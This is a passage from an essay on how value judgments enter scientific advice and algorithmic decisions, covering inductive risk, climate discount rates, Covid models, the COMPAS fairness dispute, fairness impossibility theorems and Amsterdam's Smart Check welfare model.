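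Philosophers call the matching rule for scientists the *value-free ideal*. *Inductive risk* (Dressel) defines it as the rule that scientists should avoid significant "non-epistemic" value judgments, as far as possible, when they make genuinely scientific choices. Non-epistemic values are moral or political, such as concern for public health, while *epistemic* values include accuracy and reliability. The usual reason for the ideal is democratic. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that it leaves collective goals to legitimate institutions rather than to "a handful of experts". If scientists can't meet the ideal, voters who set *w* have settled fewer of the value questions than they think.

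### How much evidence is enough

The best-known argument against the ideal of value-free science concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas (2009) observes in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* that there is always a gap between the evidence and the theory. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug didn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin before calling it safe, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

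A little algebra shows where the seriousness of a mistake comes in. Suppose that a drug is safe with probability *p*, that approving a dangerous drug does harm *A*, and that rejecting a safe one does harm *B*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *A* from approval and *p* × *B* from rejection, so approval is better when

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

If poisoning one patient is 99 times as bad as denying another a useful medicine, approving a drug requires a probability of more than 0.99 that it is safe. If the two harms are equally bad, any probability above 0.5 is enough. Laboratory tests cannot measure how much worse one harm is than the other.

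Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted most of this but denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer of the vaccine than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. If she tells both that the probability that it is safe is 0.98, the vet can go ahead while the doctor waits for a better batch.

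Jeffrey's proposal completely separates ends from means. Citizens would decide how bad each error was, a machine would supply *p*, and the formula would combine them to reach a decision. Rudner had anticipated the proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory for assigning the probabilities, and that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without assigning them probabilities.

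Rudner's objection seems to lead to an endless regress, but the regress may be harmless, since people bet sensibly on horses without first proving that their degree of confidence is right. The important question for policy is how many debatable decisions go into a figure like 0.98 before anyone reports it, and we can learn that better from an actual case than from logic.

### Three readings of the same slides

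Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, studied research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of tumors in rats given dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on its slides of female rats' livers. A pathologist reread those slides in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumor counts differed each time. The seven pathologists couldn't all agree on how to classify what they saw, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their report.

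A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may allow too much dioxin as a result, while treating every one as malignant may impose needless costs on industry. Researchers can often avoid this dilemma by hiding which animals received which dose, so that a tendency to over- or undercount affects every group equally. Hiding the doses didn't work here because most of the borderline growths were in livers that the higher doses had visibly damaged.

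The pathologists' counts still did not settle whether low doses are harmless. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of cancer, which might mean that dioxin is safe below some threshold. But each group had only 50 rats, too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed none, such as the United States. An official who received only a final estimate would not have known that it depended on whether the analysts had assumed a threshold.

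In Douglas's account, values affect how much evidence to demand, but wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. She exempts from this role for values any research in which mistakes would have no practical consequences, such as some work on beams of atoms. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, doubts that critics of the ideal can maintain such limits. He argues that if they let moral and political values influence how scientists justify hypotheses, they must also accept some of the practices behind the replication crisis, in which researchers have failed to reproduce many published results. In the dioxin case, for example, a panel that feared overregulation could cite Douglas's reasoning to defend a low tumor count. She could reply that the panel should state that concern openly, and the public could then object.

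Pathologists have to call each growth benign or malignant. A program could improve on this by giving each growth a probability of being malignant and carrying the uncertainty through to the final estimate. It could also calculate results with and without a threshold. But it would need a starting assumption about how likely a threshold is, and the rat data provide little evidence about that.

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term *trans-scientific* for questions of fact that scientists can't answer in practice. Eyal (2019), in *Trans-science as a vocation*, recalls Weinberg's estimate that it would take eight billion mice to establish whether low-level radiation causes cancer. More computing power would not supply the missing data. Experts fill such gaps with prior assumptions, cutoffs and "acceptable levels", which Eyal thinks inevitably mix facts with values.

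### What a loss in 100 years is worth today

In climate policy, one disputed value judgment is a number in a short formula. Carbon emitted today will do damage for centuries, so economists who compare that damage with the cost of preventing it need a *discount rate*, the annual percentage by which a future gain or loss counts for less. Many of them use a rule that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

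*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

- *r* is the discount rate on goods, or on the money that buys them.
- *δ* (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the reduction in the weight of people's welfare merely because it comes later.
- *η* (eta) is the elasticity from the dispute over Circular A-4, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.
- *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person.

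In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that urged deep and immediate cuts in emissions. He set *δ* at 0.1 percent and *η* at 1, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent if growth is 1.3 percent. Values close to those of William Nordhaus, his best-known critic, give 5.5 percent. The table shows the present value of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years at each rate, and how it changes if the two sides agree about growth but not about *δ* and *η*.

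| Assumptions | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today of the $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Stern's, with faster growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Close to Nordhaus's, with slower growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Close to Nordhaus's | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

The growth rate is a forecast that evidence could in principle correct. Starting from Stern's assumptions, raising only the growth rate halves the value of the loss, while changing only *δ* and *η* reduces it by more than 90 percent. So most of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus would remain even if they agreed about future growth.

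The other two terms are mainly ethical, though each has a factual part. Stern's 0.1 percent represents the chance that humanity will become extinct for some other reason, leaving nobody to suffer the loss. Apart from that, he thought it indefensible to count people for less because they live later. At 1.5 percent, a person's welfare a century from now counts less than a quarter as much as the same welfare today. Researchers can estimate *η* from how people behave, but they can't observe how much a rich generation ought to give up for a poor one. Raising *η* gives poor people more weight in today's cost-benefit analyses, but it also favors the present over a future that economists expect to be richer.

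Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, thinks the discount rate should be consistent with what investments actually earn. If capital earns 5.5 percent a year, $4.7 billion invested today will grow to $1 trillion in a century. A government that spent $100 billion today to prevent $1 trillion in climate damage a century from now would therefore leave its descendants poorer than if it had invested the money and let them cope with the damage. For this reason, Nordhaus favors modest cuts in emissions at first and much sharper ones later.

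Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's assumptions have absurd consequences. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce output by 0.01 percent a year from 2200 onward, forever. By his calculation, Stern's method would justify paying about 15 percent of a year's world consumption today, or $7 trillion, to remove it. He also listed rival ethical positions, such as a duty for each generation to leave at least as much capital as it inherited, which would permit many different discount rates.

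Nordhaus's appeal to markets has some democratic force because it takes the rate from choices people make with their own money, whereas Stern took his from moral philosophy. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, add that many people hold an "agent-relative" ethics, in which they owe more to those close to them than to distant strangers. Beckerman and Hepburn trace this view to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world. If they are right, voters asked to set *δ* would choose a higher figure than Stern's.

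People who aren't born yet can't vote or bid in markets. Nordhaus's investment argument works only if somebody actually invests the $4.7 billion and passes the proceeds to the people who suffer the damage, a weakness it shares with the Kaldor-Hicks test of hypothetical compensation. Market returns also don't reveal anyone's ethics, because different ethical assumptions can fit the same return. With growth of 2 percent, a return of 5.5 percent fits a *δ* of 1.5 and an *η* of 2, but it also fits Stern's *δ* of 0.1 with an *η* of 2.7. Taking the rate from markets is a defensible policy, but it is still an ethical choice by the government about whose preferences should govern the future.

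### What the epidemic models counted

Epidemic models show how values can enter through what a model omits. On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published simulations of Covid-19 in Britain and the United States. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain if nothing was done. They compared *mitigation*, which meant isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting people over 70, with *suppression*, which added distancing for the whole population and probably closing schools. In their simulations, mitigation still led to about 250,000 deaths and overwhelmed intensive care, so they recommended suppression. A week later the British government ordered a lockdown.

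The simulations counted infections, hospital beds and deaths. They left out lost schooling, lost income and loneliness, so they represented a school closure only as a change in how often people met. A minister could use them to estimate how many deaths a closure might prevent, but not how much children would fail to learn. The researchers wrote that they hadn't considered the ethical or economic implications, and warned that suppression would have enormous social costs. Ministers nevertheless kept telling the public that they were "following the science", which is the move premise 4 describes.

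The simulations also limited the options. Chen Shen, Nassim Taleb and Yaneer Bar-Yam objected within days that Ferguson and colleagues had left out contact tracing, which South Korea was relying on. Still, ministers had other advisers, and a model that included every harm would have taken too long. With 250,000 deaths expected, most people might have chosen suppression even after seeing all the harms. The omissions mattered more in the following months, when governments were deciding whether to reopen schools or bars first.

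Economists who added the economy to such models needed a way to compare deaths with lost output. Many put a price on each life. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues instead calculated the fewest deaths a government could achieve at each level of economic loss, and left the choice between those combinations to others.

### Ways to keep the choice open

Betz would generalize that approach. He argues that critics of the value-free ideal wrongly assume advisers must give plain answers to questions such as whether dioxin has a safe dose. Advisers can instead report a range, run several models, or state what follows from each assumption, as the table of discount rates does. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and he notes that Douglas herself recommends such conditional findings.

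Douglas had already replied to the general idea, arguing that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong and that deciding to ignore this further error is a moral judgment. Betz quotes this argument and answers that scientists can weaken a claim until no reasonable person would doubt it, and that someone who still worries might as well doubt that the external world exists.

That answer succeeds for very cautious claims, but the more cautious a claim is, the less it helps an official who has to choose a limit. A minister also can't read a thousand model runs, so somebody has to summarize them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid value judgments for deep-seated practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate. For example, the IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely"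 for at least 90 percent. An author who thinks the probability is between 85 and 95 percent has to pick a term, and may reasonably ask whether alarming people or reassuring them would be worse. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, similarly argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold that no formal method can resolve all such trade-offs.

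Hedging is still valuable. If officials had seen both dioxin limits and the assumption behind each, they could have debated the hundredfold difference between the limits, which a single figure would have hidden.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts advocates, who try to narrow the choices open to a government, with honest brokers, who try to widen or clarify them. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, and the adviser need only say where it is heading. Facts can't settle a dispute about abortion in the same way. When values conflict, Pielke wants experts to offer a range of options, including ones they dislike. But no list is complete, and a broker who drops an option as unrealistic has made a political judgment that her readers may never notice.

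Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's work on reducing emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch developed a more detailed procedure in 2015. They compare scientific advisers to mapmakers. Researchers would describe several complete policy pathways, each with its goals, means and side effects, and the public would compare them. Like Dewey, Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect people to revise their goals as they compare the pathways, so their procedure offers a way to put Habermas's pragmatistic model into practice.

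The maps can still contain hidden ends. Researchers generate many climate pathways with economic models that minimize discounted costs. In 2019 Johannes Emmerling and colleagues reported that lowering the discount rate in one such model from 5 to 2 percent more than halved the carbon budget overshoot, the excess emissions that later generations would have to remove. A reader who saw only pathways calculated at 5 percent might think it was technically necessary to leave much of the work to those generations. Researchers could repeat the exercise at several rates, but testing every combination of three values for each of five assumptions would require 243 maps.

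Politicians also fight over what policy assessments show. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of the report Edenhofer co-chaired. They evidently didn't regard the choice of categories as a technical matter.

### Cutoffs and targets in machine learning

Agencies that use machine learning to allocate help face Rudner's problem whenever they turn a prediction into a decision. In 2018 Austria's employment service announced a program that would sort jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work. Those with less than a 25 percent chance of six months' employment within two years would go into the lowest group. The service planned to concentrate its spending on the middle group, where it expected money to make the most difference.

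In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), which uses German unemployment data, Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Juan Perdomo assume a different aim, which is to find the people at greatest risk of staying out of work. A nearly identical prediction could therefore send a jobseeker with very poor prospects to the front of the line in one country and to the back in the other. Better data would make both systems more accurate but would not show which had the right aim.

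They also compare improving the predictions with expanding an agency's capacity so that it can reach more people. A data scientist who has to improve a program normally takes the number of caseworkers as given, and so never considers whether spending the money on more caseworkers would do more good. The choice between better predictions and more caseworkers is about means, and a government could put both options to its voters. The target of the prediction is harder to put to a vote because it looks like a definition. If long-term unemployment is defined as lasting more than a year, a woman who takes a badly paid job in the eleventh month counts as a success, whatever she thinks of the job.

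## Choosing a definition of fairness for an algorithm

An agency that has decided what its program should predict may also have to show that the program treats different groups fairly. A *fairness metric* is a statistical condition for judging whether it does. By 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had counted 21 definitions of fairness. Some of them conflict, so an agency that wants a fair program has to choose among them.

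### The COMPAS dispute

Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, it draws on answers to 137 questions, which come from defendants or from criminal records. None of the questions is about race.

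In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explained the evidence in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. COMPAS was right about 59 percent of white defendants and 63 percent of Black defendants, but its mistakes differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, it had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as lower risk.

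Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a "high risk" label meant the same thing for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the program in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, noting that about the same percentage of Black and white defendants at each score went on to reoffend.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found one real mistake, a data-processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. But correcting it barely changed the error rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation. ProPublica and Northpointe could both be roughly right about the figures and still disagree about whether COMPAS was fair. Both also measured reoffending by arrests, including arrests for offenses as minor as driving with an expired license, so they counted defendants who committed crimes without getting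 caught as not having reoffended.

### Why both standards can't hold

Five terms are enough to state the conflict:

- The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people labeled high risk among those who don't reoffend.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people labeled low risk among those who do reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people who reoffend among those labeled high risk.
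- *Calibration* means that a score matches the actual frequency in every group, so that 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 reoffend, whatever their race.

ProPublica wanted equal false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe and its defenders relied on predictive value and calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two standards with an identity:

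FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from the definitions. The program correctly labels a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For each correct label, it gives (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly labeled high risk by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. The program has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups.

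| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labeled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labeled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely as a harmless member of group B to get the label, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. The program's designers could remove this difference only by creating another.

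| What the designers make equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value (60%) and false negative rate (40%) | False positive rate | 40% | 17% |
| False positive rate (40%) and false negative rate (40%) | Predictive value | 60% | 39% |
| False positive rate (17%) and predictive value (60%) | False negative rate | 74% | 40% |

Equalizing both error rates at 40 percent would mean labeling another 160 harmless members of group B. Bringing group A's false positive rate down to 17 percent without changing the predictive value would mean missing another 171 of its reoffenders, some of whom would find new victims. The identity shows that the designers must accept one of these differences but gives no reason to prefer any of them, so choosing among them requires a value judgment.

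Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for programs that give scores instead of labels. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in each group, and so is the average score of people who don't. No program can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly.

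A few lines of algebra show why. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who don't, and suppose that both are the same in every group. A group's average score is then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Calibration makes the average score equal to the base rate, so

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*).

If two groups have different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *y* is 0 and *x* is 1. In that case the program gives every reoffender the highest possible score and everyone else the lowest.

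The same algebra applies to judges' predictions, so a court can't avoid the conflict by giving up its software. A more accurate program can reduce all the differences together, but it can't remove them all while it makes mistakes and the base rates differ.

### Who should choose

Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that choosing a definition of fairness is political. Engineers can treat fairness as a technical problem only if somebody has settled what it means, and the impossibility results make it unlikely that one definition will satisfy everyone. He adds that fairness can conflict with other goods. A court that equalized error rates might release more people who are dangerous, and members of the public who bore that risk could call that unfair to them.

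Following Narayanan, Wong matches each metric to the people whose interests it serves. A judge wants to know how often people labeled high risk reoffend, which is the predictive value. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being labeled high risk anyway, which is the false positive rate. In the example, a designer who equalized predictive value would satisfy the judge but leave harmless defendants in group A worse off. This is a small-scale case of premise 3 of the depoliticization objection, because whoever picks the metric settles a question that the people affected disagree about.

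Wong's remedy comes from health care, where Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed four conditions for deciding fairly which treatments to fund when people disagree about priorities. Applied to algorithms, they require that:

1. the decision makers publish their choice of metric and their reasons for it;
2. those reasons be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant;
3. people can challenge the choice, and the decision makers can revise it;
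4. a public body enforces the other three conditions.

Wong adds to the publicity condition a requirement that designers explain in plain language which groups will gain and which will lose. He also favors a stricter version of the second condition, in which decision makers look for the choice most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. A survey in which the public votes on what the program may consider would not be enough for him, because nobody has to give reasons or respond to them.

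The stricter condition is reasonable but not neutral. It requires decision makers to give priority to whoever has the strongest complaint, much as a health ministry might judge each plan by its worse score. A citizen who cares most about the total number of crimes could reject it. Wong's procedure therefore requires some agreement about how to treat losers, though less than agreeing on a single definition of fairness would.

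COMPAS shows why Wong wants publicity. He credits Northpointe with publishing its measure and its reasons, but the company did so only after ProPublica had criticized it, and it still refused to disclose its calculations. In other cases there may be no decision to publish. Green (2021) points out in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that machine learning, by default, usually produces scores that mean roughly the same thing for each group. An agency that had never discussed fairness would probably end up near Northpointe's standard, just as an analyst who never discusses income weights counts every dollar equally.

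### Whether most of the metrics measure fairness

Wong assumes that people on different sides have equally justifiable views of fairness. But if most of the metrics have nothing to do with fairness, a vote between them would rest on a mistake. The philosopher Brian Hedden takes roughly this position in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), which considers 11 metrics and argues that none is necessary for fairness except perhaps calibration.

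His argument uses coins. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random, and each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into one of two rooms. A program reads each label, reports it as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The program ignores the rooms, and no other program could be expected to predict better. Hedden thinks it is obviously fair to everyone, yet the coins can fall out like this:

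| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated, but every other metric on Hedden's list differs between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. The example counts against Northpointe's use of predictive value as well as ProPublica's use of error rates.

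This is because more people in room B have coins close to 0.5, which are hard to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, had applied this idea to real decisions. In their view, a fair rule treats people at the margin alike, so two defendants with the same risk get the same decision. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when a rule treats equal risks equally. Suppose a judge detains everyone with a risk above 50 percent. To equalize the error rates, she might have to raise the cutoff to 60 percent for Black defendants and lower it to 40 percent for white defendants. She would then detain a white defendant with a risk of 45 percent and release a Black defendant with a risk of 55 percent.

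In a talk abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, a post on Columbia's statistics blog, Goel adds that equal error rates can harm the groups they are meant to protect. If defendants and their likely victims live in the same neighborhoods, for example, releasing more defendants who are dangerous could hurt those neighborhoods most. But Goel warns that calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. A bank could score loan applicants only by district and give everyone in a poor district a score of 0.5 because half of its residents repay. If Black and white residents of each district repaid at the same rate, the scores would be calibrated by race, but the bank would still refuse careful borrowers because of where they lived.

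Critics have raised several objections to Hedden's example. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues. They argue that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on the records of other people who resemble him. He may reasonably want assurance that the errors of such a method don't fall mainly on people like him. Lily Hu, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to calibration itself. A program may be calibrated for Black and white defendants but not for young and old ones, and no imperfect program can be calibrated for every group to which people belong, so its scores never mean the same thing for everyone. The encyclopedia also discusses Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who think a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and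 its makers could have improved it at reasonable cost.

Hedden's one example of a fair program with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require equal ones. This is progress, and it came from argument rather than a vote. He doesn't claim that COMPAS resembles his coin example, since race, unlike the room someone is in, affects people's lives and therefore their scores. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong.

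Hedden's conclusion is also about predictions, but courts have to make decisions. As with the drug in Rudner's argument about evidence, the judge's cutoff of 50 percent makes sense only if detaining a harmless person is exactly as bad as releasing a dangerous one. Hedden mentions that officials might use different cutoffs for different groups, pay reparations or change the tax code. He compares this to congestion charges, which cost poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could keep a simple charge and cut poor people's taxes instead of designing the charge to reduce both traffic and inequality. If he is right, philosophers can rule out some bad arguments in the dispute over metrics, but citizens will still disagree about cutoffs, reparations and taxes.

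### Changing what the decision does

Green agrees with Hedden that reformers should look beyond the program, but for a different reason. He thinks the dilemma is so troubling only because researchers study a single decision and treat everything around it as fixed. A program that predicted perfectly for the two groups of 1,000 would make no errors, so it would satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe. But it would also label 500 members of group A and 300 of group B as high risk, and a court that relied on it would jail them in those proportions. Green argues that past and present discrimination in the United States helped create the difference in risk, so relying on an accurate program would punish Black communities for conditions others imposed on them.

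Green recommends two kinds of reform. His *relational* response reduces the difference between the groups before anyone reaches court, through measures such as education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which research has linked to lower crime. His *structural* response reduces the harm of a high score. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, and he reports that they saw no increase in reoffending. Courts could also respond to high risk with practical support instead of jail.

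Green overstates what these reforms can do by promising an escape from the impossibility results. Until base rates are equal, a court that still detains anyone on the basis of imperfect predictions will face the same conflict between definitions of fairness. Better schools may take a generation to affect crime, and a judge has to rule on bail this week. Offering support changes which mistakes matter, but those mistakes still do harm. If a city's support program had only 300 places, people whom the algorithm wrongly rated as low risk would miss out on help they needed.

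But Green is right that choosing a metric can distract people from a larger choice. He cites Wong's proposal for democratic decisions about metrics and replies that citizens should also decide how to reform discriminatory policies and whether to use algorithms at all. If people at a public meeting could decide whether to equalize false positive rates but could not propose detaining fewer people, the meeting would be democratic only in a limited way.

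### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam took unusual care in trying to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications deserve investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Welfare investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

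The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and gave the journalists several versions of it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the original version for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. An application is "sound" here if it didn't need investigating.

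| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applications that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Sound applications that it flagged, as a share of all applications | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications that it flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applications that were sound | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the last one, because a flag on a Dutch application was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalize the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the *false positive share*. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and they thought the last measure concerned efficiency more than harm.

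Their reason was a good one, but the measure can be equal for two groups even when people with sound applications face very different risks of investigation. Suppose that 90 of 100 applications from older people need investigating, and the model flags all 10 sound ones. Among younger people, 10 of 100 applications need investigating, and the model flags 10 of the 90 sound ones. Wrongly flagged applications make up 10 percent of all applications in each group, yet an older person with a sound application is certain to face investigation, while a younger one has a one-in-nine chance.

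The first tests, in 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, and found that they had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals. The data scientists then *reweighted* the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and more to those whose applications had been sound. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this nearly removed the difference in the false positive share. But it increased the difference in how often flags were mistaken, and also the model's bias against full-time parents, which the city hadn't checked for.

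Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole and calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. That slightly overstates the theorems, which show only that some difference must remain. A more accurate model could have reduced several differences at once. Amsterdam's designers were adjusting a model that learned from caseworkers' past decisions, which officials admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

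In the fall of 2021, the city began consulting its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, about Smart Check. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. But after six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, and that an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Its members objected to a welfare system based on suspicion and had little interest in which errors the city equalized. Advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and burdensome paperwork instead.

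The project's manager thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to have agreed. He may have been right that it wouldn't have, but its objection was also a position on what the welfare office is for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, made a similar point when he asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who hadn't applied for benefits they were entitled to. The city went ahead anyway. After years of work, it told the elected city council about Smart Check only in the month it planned to start the pilot.

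During the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. With so few applications, some of this may have been chance, but the city couldn't say with confidence that the model didn't discriminate. The team wanted about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticize him.

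Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process," which has its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council didn't dispute that the old process discriminated, and said the council's members had always thought so. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

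## How much people disagree about ends

Amsterdam's Participation Council and the city's officials disagreed about what a welfare office is for, but one dispute doesn't show how common such disagreement is. The more common it is, the more the depoliticization objection matters. If everyone in the country wanted the same weight *w*, the health ministry could program that number and nobody would have grounds to complain that it had settled a political question for them.

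### Valence and position issues

Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, distinguished *position issues*, on which voters want different things, such as higher or lower taxes, from *valence issues*, on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome. Political scientists often picture parties as moving along a line from left to right in search of votes, and Stokes argued that this picture suits only position issues. Corruption was a valence issue in the 1952 presidential election, when Republicans campaigned against corruption in Washington. Both parties opposed it, and they argued about who was to blame and who would clean it up.

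People can share a goal and still disagree about who should benefit, which makes choosing a government different from hiring a contractor. Suppose a city has ten police patrols, and each would prevent three burglaries a month in the north or two in the south. Everyone wants fewer burglaries. A program that minimizes the total sends all ten patrols north and prevents 30, while an even split prevents only 25. Reducing burglary is a valence issue, but allocating the patrols raises a position issue, which is whether an even split is worth five more burglaries a month. People who share several goals can also disagree about how to rank them.

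Researchers now also use "valence" for what voters think of the parties themselves. In *Party strategies*, Magyar, Wagner and Zur use it for a party's reputation for competence, integrity and unity. People who recommend AI rule because machines are capable and can't take bribes are making a valence argument in this later sense. The argument may be good, but voters can't learn from it where the patrols will go.

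### Stealth democracy

Many people seem to believe that politics consists almost entirely of valence issues. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse held focus groups around the United States in 1997 and commissioned a national survey in the late spring of 1998. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they conclude that most Americans want democratic procedures to exist but stay out of sight, like a stealth bomber that shows up on radar only when its owners want it to.

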